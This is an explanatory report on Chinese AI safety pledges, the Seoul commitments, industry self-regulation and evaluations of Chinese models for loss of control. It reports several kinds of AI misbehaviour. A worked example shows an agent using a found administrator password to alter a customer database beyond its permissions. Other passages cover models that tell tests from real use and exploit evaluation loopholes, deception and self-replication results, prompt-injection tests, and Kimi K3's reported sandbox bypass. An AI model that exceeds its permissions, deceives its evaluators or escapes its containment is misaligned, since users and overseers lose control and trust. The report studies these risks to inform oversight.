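In May 2024, seven months before the AIIA released its pledge, 16 companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them. Singer says the organisers had also approached other Chinese developers before the summit, and he doesn't think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest. In late January 2025, he hoped that more would sign at the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined ten days later, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI.

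The main difference from the Chinese pledge is that Seoul signatories promise to decide in advance what would make them stop. The process has four steps:

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
2. It assesses its models against these thresholds before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also monitors how close a model is to crossing one.
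3. It applies safeguards to keep the risk below the thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by securing its weights.
4. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework describing this process by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by an American research organisation, listed all three Chinese signatories among the companies that had not yet published one.

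The final step is the strongest promise any Chinese company has made in these documents, because it can apply during training, before a dangerous model exists. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted it and noted that a Chinese company had accepted it.

The Seoul commitments still give companies a lot of discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It can change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it can withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the two governments define as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A Chinese developer whose best model trails the American leaders could claim it has no frontier AI, even if the model is capable enough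 to cause serious harm.

Signatories of the Chinese pledge promise to test AI models in general, including specialised ones, such as a medical model, that would not count as frontier AI. They also make more detailed promises about data and infrastructure than the Seoul signatories and, unlike them, specifically promise safety measures for open-source releases. This last promise is relevant in China because many leading developers there publish their models' weights. However, the signatories promise only "appropriate" measures, which could be anything from removing dangerous training data to adding a warning to the download page.

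The Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul commitments in their promises on testing, transparency and research, but they omit the thresholds and the duty to stop that are central to the Seoul text. Singer concludes from the shared language that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. AI Frontiers overstates the resemblance when it writes that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" those made in Seoul.

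CAICT's summary of Seoul in its January 2026 report has a similar gap. CAICT says the signatories promised to complete specified tests before release, but mentions neither the thresholds nor the promise not to develop or deploy. A Chinese company that relied on this summary could think it had already promised much the same thing at home.

Singer suggests that the Chinese drafters avoided red lines because the government wanted to show its support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. A strict limit could have looked like a return to heavy regulation. This explanation is plausible, since the leadership wants AI to strengthen the economy, but Singer offers no direct evidence of what the drafters discussed. CAICT comes closer to the Seoul approach in its 2026 report. It advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites as an example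 OpenAI's framework, which links risk levels to deployment decisions. Chinese companies could adopt such criteria under the existing pledge by making their baselines stricter and deciding what to do when a model fails to meet them.

As of September 2025, CAICT counted 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, which matches the original 16 plus the four that joined in February. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent therefore had still not signed, and neither pledge committed them to stop developing a model whose risks they could not control.

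### A worked example: an agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a developer that has accepted all three texts is preparing to release an agent that repairs faults in billing software. The agent has permission to change files in one folder. The developer's red team gives it the same repair job 200 times. In six runs, without being told to, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old log file, uses it to open the customer database, and changes records so that its repair will work.

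| What the developer has to do | AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Commitments Framework, 2025 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Red-team the model, using tests of its own choice | The same | Assess severe risks and red-team for severe and novel threats |
| Deal with the fault | Follow its own process for reducing risks | The same | Reduce the risk if it reaches a threshold |
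| Delay the launch | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Yes, for as long as the risk is not below the threshold |
| Inform the public | Disclose the agent's limits and potential risks | The same | Report limits and unsuitable uses, but sensitive details can stay private |
| Study the cause | Assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and share findings | No specific duty unless someone could misuse the agent | Keep improving its methods of assessing and reducing risk |

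Under the Chinese texts, whether the developer kept its commitments depends largely on the baseline it wrote for itself. If that baseline barred agents from using passwords they were not given, releasing this agent unchanged would break the developer's own rule and cast doubt on its promise to manage risk. If the baseline covered only banned content and data leaks, the six runs might not count as a failure. Outsiders could tell which case applied only if the developer had published its baseline.

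Under the Seoul commitments, the developer first has to decide whether an agent using stolen passwords to finish its task is a severe risk. The customer can probably restore altered billing records, but the same behaviour could do far more damage in a power grid, and a more capable version might get around stronger barriers. A careful developer would therefore set a threshold for the behaviour itself, without waiting for it to cause a disaster.

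At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed on a separate statement whose examples of severe risk include AI's ability to evade human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. China did not sign it. Under the company commitments, developers should align their thresholds with relevant international agreements their own governments have joined, so an American signatory has a stronger reason than Zhipu AI to treat the agent's behaviour as severe.

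Suppose the developer now removes stray passwords, tightens the agent's permissions and requires a person to approve any access to the database. It repeats the 200 runs and sees no violations. This is encouraging, but if the runs are independent, a true violation rate of up to about 1.5% would still be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level. At 10,000 repair jobs a day, that could mean as many as 150 violations daily. The agent might also behave better because it recognises the test.

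A numerical threshold would help the developer decide whether 200 clean runs are enough. If it had decided beforehand to tolerate at most one violation in 10,000 runs, 200 would be far too few, and it would have to keep testing or add safeguards that work even when the agent misbehaves. Under the Seoul commitments, thresholds don't have to be numerical, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. A promise to keep agents "sufficiently controllable" is too vague for that.

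The fix might have failed, with the agent still opening the database in six runs out of 200. A developer following Seoul could not then release the agent if this rate was above its threshold, and would have to stop developing it if no safeguard could bring the rate down. A developer following only the 2024 and 2025 Chinese texts could use its own risk process, warn customers in the service agreement that the agent may exceed its permissions, and launch on schedule. A more recent Chinese pledge addresses such behaviour more directly. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that in November 2026, CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others promised monitoring and automatic cut-offs to stop agents from exceeding their authority.

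## Why do industry associations run the pledges, and what force do they have?

Chinese officials use industry associations to get companies to accept rules that the government isn't ready to impose by law. Companies usually agree because signing requires little of them, keeps them on good terms with regulators and gives them some influence over the standards that may follow. An association can warn a signatory that breaks its promises, criticise it in public and sometimes expel it from the pledge, but it has no legal power to stop the company from releasing a model.

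Pledges therefore have the most force when a regulator backs them. So far, regulators have mainly backed pledges about online content, advertising and personal data.

### How a pledge is made

A Chinese pledge often starts with a government policy and may end as a technical standard.

1. The government asks for self-discipline. For example, the official guidelines on AI agents of May 2026, described in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), included strengthening it among their tasks.
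2. A state-linked body drafts the text, often with companies. CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments. It also drafted a convention on agents with Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu and others, 20 organisations in all, according to ITHome's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*.
3. Companies sign or launch the pledge at a public event. When 28 internet companies signed a pledge on personal data in 2019, a deputy director of the ministry bureau that had guided the drafting posed for a photograph with them, according to ZOL's *《用户个人信息收集使用自律公约》签约仪式举行* (2019).
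4. The association asks signatories to check themselves or to disclose what they have done. The AIIA puts companies' disclosures on a public website.
5. Parts of the pledge may pass into standards. CAICT's January 2026 report mentions an industry standard on managing AI risk, which CAICT is leading. It covers how a company organises its safety work, its procedures and its controls, much like the first of the AI Safety Commitments.

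CAICT and its partners launched the agent convention at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. CAICT said the convention carried out the self-discipline task in the May guidelines, so the companies made this voluntary promise six months after the government asked for it.

Official priorities also shaped the content. In July 2026 the CAC proposed an international initiative on "mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability" among agents, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026). The forum at Wuzhen had the same theme. Only three of the convention's eight measures are mainly about security, governance or users' rights. Most of the others are about connecting agents to each other and getting more industries and countries to use them.

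The last step matters most for a pledge's force, because regulators and customers can require a company to meet a standard. Companies also help write these standards. Volcano Engine, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and Lenovo worked on seven national standards for connecting agents, published in June 2026, according to etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (2026). The market regulator plans to make the standards on agents' identity codes mandatory in due course. An identity code would help investigators find out whose agent caused an accident, but would not help anyone stop the agent.

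### The pledges of 2002 and 2019

The Internet Society of China, an association under the industry ministry, set the pattern in 2002 with its *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (text from CECC, a US congressional commission on China). The pledge aimed to establish a "self-regulating mechanism" for the internet industry and promote its sound development. Signatories promised, among other things, not to spread information that might endanger state security or disrupt social stability. Companies were thus helping the government enforce its priorities, and the newer pledges are similar in that respect.

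The AIIA published its own draft pledge on 31 May 2019, translated in New America's *Translation* (2019). Under Article 5, companies would ensure that people could supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the harm of losing control of it. This promises human control more directly than anything in the AI Safety Commitments, which the same alliance issued five years later. On this subject, the Commitments mention only research into "uncontrollable elements".

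The 2019 drafters were probably thinking of machines like self-driving cars, which a driver can take over by grabbing the wheel. It is less obvious what taking over means for a language model that thousands of people are using at once. A developer could still have applied the principle to AI agents, which can do damage before anyone notices.

Under the draft, companies would also promise to build up industry supervision and make principles such as controllability easier to measure. The draft did not specify who would supervise or what would happen to a company that broke its promises.

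### Do the 2026 pacts require that people can stop an agent?

The Internet Society released a pact on AI agents and personal data in July 2026. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). TechNode says the pact is meant to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data, and mentions no duty to let people stop an agent.

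The Wuzhen convention comes closer. Lianhe Zaobao reports that, besides the monitoring and cut-offs that companies promised, the convention stresses users' right to final control over "important matters". A cut-off (熔断, the word for a circuit breaker) works automatically when a monitoring system detects something abnormal, so it fails if the agent's behaviour looks normal. Final control depends instead on a person, who has to know what the agent is doing.

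Neither amounts to a general right to stop an agent. Suppose someone asks an agent to organise a trip. Final control over important matters might mean that the user approves each payment. But the agent could write to dozens of hotels and share the user's passport details with them, and the user might have no way to interrupt it. Whether this breaks the convention would depend on whether the emails count as important, and on who decides.

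### What happens to a company that breaks a pledge

The Internet Society's 2019 pledge on personal data has the clearest enforcement procedure. A committee of the society organises regular self-checks, and anyone may complain to it about a signatory. If the committee confirms a breach, it tells the company to correct the problem and can then warn the company, notify others or censure it publicly. It passes evidence of illegal conduct to the authorities. It can't fine a company, and the pledge has no provision for expelling one.

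| Pledge | Human control of AI | How the association checks | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Society, 2002 | Not covered | Investigates complaints from signatories | Inform the other signatories or cancel the company's membership of the pledge |
| AIIA draft, 2019 | People can supervise a system and take it over | No procedure; companies accept public supervision | Nothing specified |
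| Internet Society on personal data, 2019 | Not covered | Self-checks and complaints from anyone | Warning, notice, public censure, referral to the authorities |
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Research on "uncontrollable elements" | Companies' own disclosures | Nothing specified |
| Internet Society on agents and personal data, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Wuzhen agent convention, November 2026 | Automatic cut-offs; users' final control over important matters | Companies accept supervision by industry bodies and the public | None reported |

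Referral to the authorities is the strongest of these powers, because regulators can take actions that associations can't. But it only helps if the company has broken a law. A company that mishandles personal data probably has, but one that knowingly releases an agent that sometimes ignores instructions to stop may not have, since no binding Chinese rule sets a test for whether agents obey such instructions.

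Expulsion from the AIIA would not hurt a Chinese AI developer much either, because it could go on selling its models. In American finance, a broker generally has to belong to a self-regulatory organisation to deal with the public, and that organisation can fine or expel it. Graylin and colleagues report that Paul Triolo, at the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, raised a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organisation for AI in the United States.

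Pledges have more force when a government agency organises them directly. In June 2026 the CAC guided large platforms in drafting a pact against online content that harms companies, according to United Daily News' *大陸發布網路平台新公約* (2026). One of their promises was not to recommend AI-generated negative content about companies. The CAC said it would keep pressing the platforms to carry out the pact.

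Beijing's market regulator went further in October 2026, when it had eight internet companies sign a pact on online marketing. ITHome's *北京组织百度、巨量引擎、腾讯、快手、京东集团、美团、360、凤凰网签署《互联网营销宣传自律公约》* reports that the companies must verify advertisers' identities and keep the records for at least three years. They also promised to give investigators data and help them enforce the law.

An inspector can check whether a company has kept a file for three years much more easily than whether its safety measures are "appropriate", the standard that the AI Safety Commitments set for open-source releases. The marketing pact is also based on existing advertising and consumer protection laws, so a company that ignores it will often break one of those laws too.

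### What companies gain by signing, and what they risk by refusing

Signing gives a company public credit for responsible behaviour in return for promises it can largely define for itself. It also helps the company's relations with the AIIA. According to SESEC, the alliance's plans for 2026 included a national testing platform, a collection of promising uses for AI, closer links between the industry and its investors, and help with expanding abroad. SESEC does not say that members must sign the safety pledge to benefit from these, but a company that wants them has a reason to stay friendly with the alliance, which also runs the pledge.

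Influence over standards may be worth more. The AIIA published 58 technical specifications in 2025. A company that helps write one can steer it towards methods it already uses, while its competitors have to adapt. Company involvement also helps the regulator, because engineers at Tencent or Huawei know what is practical. But companies may leave out tests their own products would fail.

The penalty for staying out of an AIIA pledge seems small. Moonshot AI was not among the first 17 signatories of the AI Safety Commitments, but it later released one of China's leading models. A pledge organised by the CAC would be harder to refuse, because companies need the agency's approval to offer a chatbot to the public. Few companies would want to risk declining, even though the CAC might not punish them for it.

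A signature is weak evidence of what a company believes, because a developer would sign whether it worried about losing control of its models or only wanted to stay on good terms with a regulator.

### Lessons from the chemical industry

The best-known research on whether industry pledges change behaviour is about American chemical companies. In 1984 a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association later set up a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on safety and pollution. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no formal penalties for members that ignored the codes.

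In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution of the association's members with that of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law required from factories, and took account of how poisonous each chemical was. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

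One objection is that companies with worse pollution problems may have been more likely to join. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that plants owned by members released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, which the programme appeared to reduce by more than half. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. A pledge may therefore work better when it helps companies do something already in their interest.

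If the same is true of AI, pledges should do more to prevent ordinary agent failures than to prevent a catastrophe. A developer whose agent deletes a customer's files loses the customer, so it has good reason to install a cut-off. If a model escaped from its developer and caused worldwide damage, most of the damage would fall on people who were never the company's customers.

### How far the research applies to China

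The American chemical association was a private body, while the AIIA belongs to a network that has ties to the industry ministry. Those ties might supply the sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. A 2010 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel gives this idea some support. They looked at American factories that had promised to audit their own compliance with environmental law, and found that factories were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely.

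Regulators watch Chinese AI companies closely. But Short and Toffel also found that factories were less likely to keep their promises if they had made them under an explicit threat of punishment. Some Chinese pledges may have this weakness, because it is hard to tell how freely a company signs a text that its regulator has asked for. Close surveillance also helps only with what the regulator is looking for. The CAC focuses on content, so its scrutiny gives companies little reason to test whether their agents can evade a shutdown.

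An association's ties to government could also weaken a pledge. In a February 2026 speech, an industry ministry official asked the AIIA both to strengthen self-discipline and to help shape a globally competitive industry. An association with both jobs may hesitate to criticise a successful company in public, especially if foreign customers would hear the criticism. American trade associations face the same conflict, but American newspapers, courts and campaigners can expose a member company more easily than their Chinese equivalents can.

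King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care was failing only because the law required every large factory to report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. Chinese developers have no similar duty to report how often their models deceive testers or exceed their permissions, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if the AI Safety Commitments were failing in the same way.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT proposes that the industry use test environments and third parties to check whether companies' disclosures are true and their measures work. This would bring the pledge closer to the later version of Responsible Care, which required outside certification. The testers would still have to be willing to publish bad results about important members.

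### Incentives against restraint

Competition gives companies the most immediate reason not to slow down. Alvin Wang Graylin reports that the Shanghai conference had more than 100 AI models on display in 2025 and far fewer a year later, as weaker developers dropped out. The survivors earn little from text services inside China and get a growing share of their revenue from abroad. A developer that delays a model for several months of safety testing could lose foreign customers it can't easily replace. Those customers might also reward trustworthiness, but prices and abilities are much easier to compare than safety.

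Companies are under pressure to let agents do more on their own. In May 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposed that the industry measure success by "daily active agents", the number of agents working and delivering results each day. According to Baidu (2026), he predicted that the worldwide figure could eventually pass 10 billion. He also said agents were developing from passive responders into autonomous executors. Baidu supports both 2026 pacts on agents. An agent that often stops to ask for permission could still count as active, but it would get less done, so a company pursuing this measure has a reason to define "important matters" narrowly.

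Local governments push in the same direction. They offer AI companies office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, which Graylin's contacts consider the most valuable of the three. Superiors judge local officials on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. A serious AI accident would damage stability, but officials get no obvious credit when a cautious developer prevents one.

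State ownership could make restraint easier. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model, and says its valuation depends partly on expected state support. Such a company can delay a release more easily than a start-up that is running out of money. But DeepSeek's valuation also depends on its reputation as a national champion, which it can keep only by keeping up with American competitors.

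Some companies are openly aiming for the systems that worry Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). Alibaba had signed the AI Safety Commitments nine months earlier, but they set no limit on how capable a model may become, so Wu's statements did not break them.

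Johnson argues that the government shares this ambition. He points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry, and to a series of local AGI programmes. These show that officials are funding the research. He also treats Wu's remark as a sign of what the party believes, which is less convincing because a chief executive also has reason to impress investors. Some of the national policies he cites are about spreading existing AI through industry, and the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

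Newer evidence supports Johnson's view that AGI has a place in national planning. HK01's *世界互聯網大會* (2026) reports a speech in which Hong Kong's technology minister, Sun Dong, said that China's current five-year plan supports exploring ways to develop AGI. He spoke at the forum where CAICT and its partners launched the agent convention.

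## What do tests of Chinese models show about control?

The main evaluations have not found a Chinese model that its operators could not stop, but they have found some of the abilities a model would need to escape control. In July 2026, for example, British and American government testers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could occasionally attack a small simulated company network from start to finish without human help. Researchers later reported that the same model had got around the limits of a test environment.

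The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written the most detailed Chinese method for judging such results, but developers don't have to follow it. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a developer cannot withdraw one that does badly on a later test.

### How the Shanghai framework works

The two organisations published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. They meant it as an example for developers to adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Unlike the AI Safety Commitments, the framework sets out in advance what should make a developer add safeguards or stop.

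Its two warning levels come from an earlier paper by the laboratory, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The title refers to a 45-degree line on a graph of capability against safety, along which the two would advance together. A red line marks a danger nobody should accept, and a yellow line shows that a model is getting close to it. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, but once it crosses that line, the developer has to provide much stronger evidence of safety.

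In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer formerly known as Zhipu AI, published a companion for open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, follow the same six stages as the main framework. Suppose a developer is worried that its new agent might copy itself onto outside servers. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It identifies the risk by working out how the harm could come about.
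2. It sets a yellow and a red line, taking account of three things. The deployment environment includes the networks the agent can reach and the people overseeing it. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, which can be a criminal or the model itself. The enabling capability is the skill that makes the harm possible, such as renting a server and installing software on it.
3. It analyses the risk before training, before release and after release, to find out whether the model has crossed a line.
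4. It puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. It adds safeguards and evaluates the model again, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. Throughout, risk committees and review boards check that staff are following the process.

What the developer may do next depends on the zone and on whether it will keep the model on its own servers.

| Zone | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
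|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Release the weights, if modified versions would also be acceptably safe |
| Yellow | Deploy with stronger safeguards and special authorisation | Release in stages or only to vetted users, or offer hosted access while evaluating a full release |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release; if the weights are already public, rely on other organisations to limit the damage |

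There is no formula for combining the three factors. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues add a fourth, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four. The addition is reasonable because a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous where people repair them quickly. But a developer that wants to release a model can then easily argue that society will cope.

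The framework sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The last is probably the hardest to measure. One biological red line is making harmful agents easier to obtain and spread, and evaluators can start testing for that with existing sets of biology questions. But no set of questions can establish what a model would do if it had a chance to evade its operators, so the laboratory tests more specific behaviour, including deception, self-copying and unsupervised AI research.

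Z.AI has come closest to adopting the framework. Three of its employees contributed to the open-weight companion, which cites the release of its GLM-5.3 model as an example of good practice. In August 2026 Z.AI announced that vetted security partners would evaluate the model before wider access, and that it would publish the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. However, the companion's recommendations are for developers in general and do not commit Z.AI to following them. Z.AI delayed the release because of dual-use risk, meaning that people might misuse the model, and not because GLM-5.3 had shown any sign of resisting control.

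### Deception, self-copying and AI research

The laboratory published its first evaluation alongside the framework in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed recent models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

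No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research or cyber offence. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion.

These results are more than a year old, and most leading models have since become reasoning models, so the behaviour that put a few models in the yellow zone in 2025 may be more common today. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* described the risk from AI research as manageable only "under current deployment conditions". The same model might belong in a different zone if a company gave it access to its training code and many chips.

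The laboratory's follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), focused on five areas, including the three most relevant to control. The researchers added a deception experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. They also added a self-replication scenario with scarce resources.

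They also changed what they examined under uncontrolled AI research, looking at agents that add to their own memories and tools as they work and might become less safe in the process. This is less dramatic than the self-improvement Zheng Nanning warned about, but it can happen with products that people already use. It also shows a weakness of testing only before release, since an agent that passes in March may have different tools and behave differently by June.

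Reassuringly, agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe as a result. The researchers also tested ways to reduce the risks, which is useful because a developer whose model is in the yellow zone needs to know which safeguards work.

The laboratory builds frontier models itself and has an interest in showing that its framework is practical. A Tsinghua University web page claims that "international AI safety institutions" have adopted the July 2025 report by Chen and colleagues, but the page does not name any of these institutions or any company.

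### What a laboratory test can prove

People would lose control of a model only if it were able to get around its operators, it used that ability, and they failed to stop it. Ability is the easiest of these to test. Evaluators often start with skills that come well before the dangerous behaviour. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, calls these skills "precursors". For example, an agent that can't install software on a remote computer is unlikely to copy itself there, even if it tries to.

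A model's tendencies are harder to test. Tse and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the deception that worries Andrew Yao is already a practical problem for evaluators.

Evaluators usually learn more from a bad result than from a good one. A model that copies itself to another machine even once can do so under those conditions, but one that never does may be incapable, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or too little time. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary tests as showing only the minimum a model might do in the worst case. They recommend that evaluators also modify the model, for example by training it further on harmful material, to estimate the worst case more closely.

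Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. Researchers often give a model the tools and access it needs, whereas an escaped agent would have to find computing power, pay for it and avoid notice for weeks. A yellow result for self-replication shows that one barrier has weakened, but not that a model could survive outside its developer's control.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

One-off evaluations also become outdated quickly, so Concordia AI runs a platform that tests models repeatedly. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 leading developers around the world, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it tracked cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The index for loss of control had risen by 50%.

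Such an index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves, so it can rise when a model becomes more capable even if its behaviour stays the same. This is a sensible way to measure risk, since a model that ignores instructions is more dangerous if it is more capable. But readers can't tell from the index alone whether developers have become more careless or their models more capable.

The report for the first quarter of 2026 separated these trends more clearly. According to Concordia AI's summary, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety related to loss of control "stagnates". Chinese developers have an obvious reason to put misuse first, since their regulators check for unlawful content, not deception. But the platform also covers foreign developers, so Chinese rules can explain only part of the pattern.

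Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. The next month it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of this increase may be due to the new version, because harder tests or different scoring can raise the indices even when the models have changed little. Still, much more capable models came out in 2026, so some real increase is likely.

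Concordia AI campaigns for more attention to catastrophic risks, and a rising index supports its case. It also sells advice, and it co-writes guidance with a developer whose models it may have to evaluate. Its newest evaluation, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026), shows one way to handle such conflicts of interest. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee fixed in advance regardless of the outcome. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

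These terms are better than those of most commercial testing because DeepSeek couldn't make payment depend on a good result. But a developer can still choose its evaluator, and an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. European Union rules also use the term "systemic risk", and they require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, even if the weights are open. DeepSeek may therefore have commissioned the assessment partly because of European law, although a company that only wanted to look responsible could have tested the model itself.

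### British and American tests of Chinese models

Foreign governments don't depend on Chinese developers for work, but they have their own interests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the American testing. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on advanced chips. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, and a large American lead can help the department argue that its controls are working.

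That interest was plain in its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented the models' security flaws and censorship as possible risks to American national security, and reported that DeepSeek was helping to spread Chinese AI around the world. In one test directly about control, evaluators planted malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. When an agent follows such instructions, the user loses control of it to an attacker, not to the AI itself.

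NIST confirms that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but it trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. If that gap persisted, by about March 2027 Chinese developers would have models comparable to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This estimate is crude because OpenAI may have been using unreleased models and the gap can change quickly.

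Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates. They also gave results for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks the month before.

The testers used two main tasks. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, using 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

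| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

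UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

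The table compares the models' abilities and understates the practical danger from Kimi K3. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have safeguards enabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with a cyberattack from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

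The assessment doesn't test whether Kimi K3 would attack anything without instructions. Its hacking ability still matters for control because an agent that can break into other computers has more ways to get around its operators. The assessment also doesn't cover Alibaba's Qwen, another important Chinese model family.

### Did Kimi K3 escape from a test?

A separate report about Kimi K3 describes behaviour closer to loss of control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites researchers who said that the model bypassed a UK AISI testing sandbox in August 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American organisation, and says the model exploited a loophole during cybersecurity testing. Both accounts could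 be right if Frontier Security was using UK AISI's testing software, which the institute makes available to others.

This doesn't prove that Kimi K3 wanted to escape. In a cybersecurity test, researchers ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses, and it may treat a flaw in the sandbox as one more weakness. The sandbox's failure matters more than the model's intention, because developers rely on sandboxes to test dangerous abilities safely. A model that can leave one might do real damage before its developer knows whether it is dangerous.

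The report also weakens an argument from Chinese industry. According to The Korea Times, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers were debating. He suggested that Chinese companies might need to "speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If Kimi K3 did get around its sandbox, Chinese developers can already study one of these risks without speeding up.

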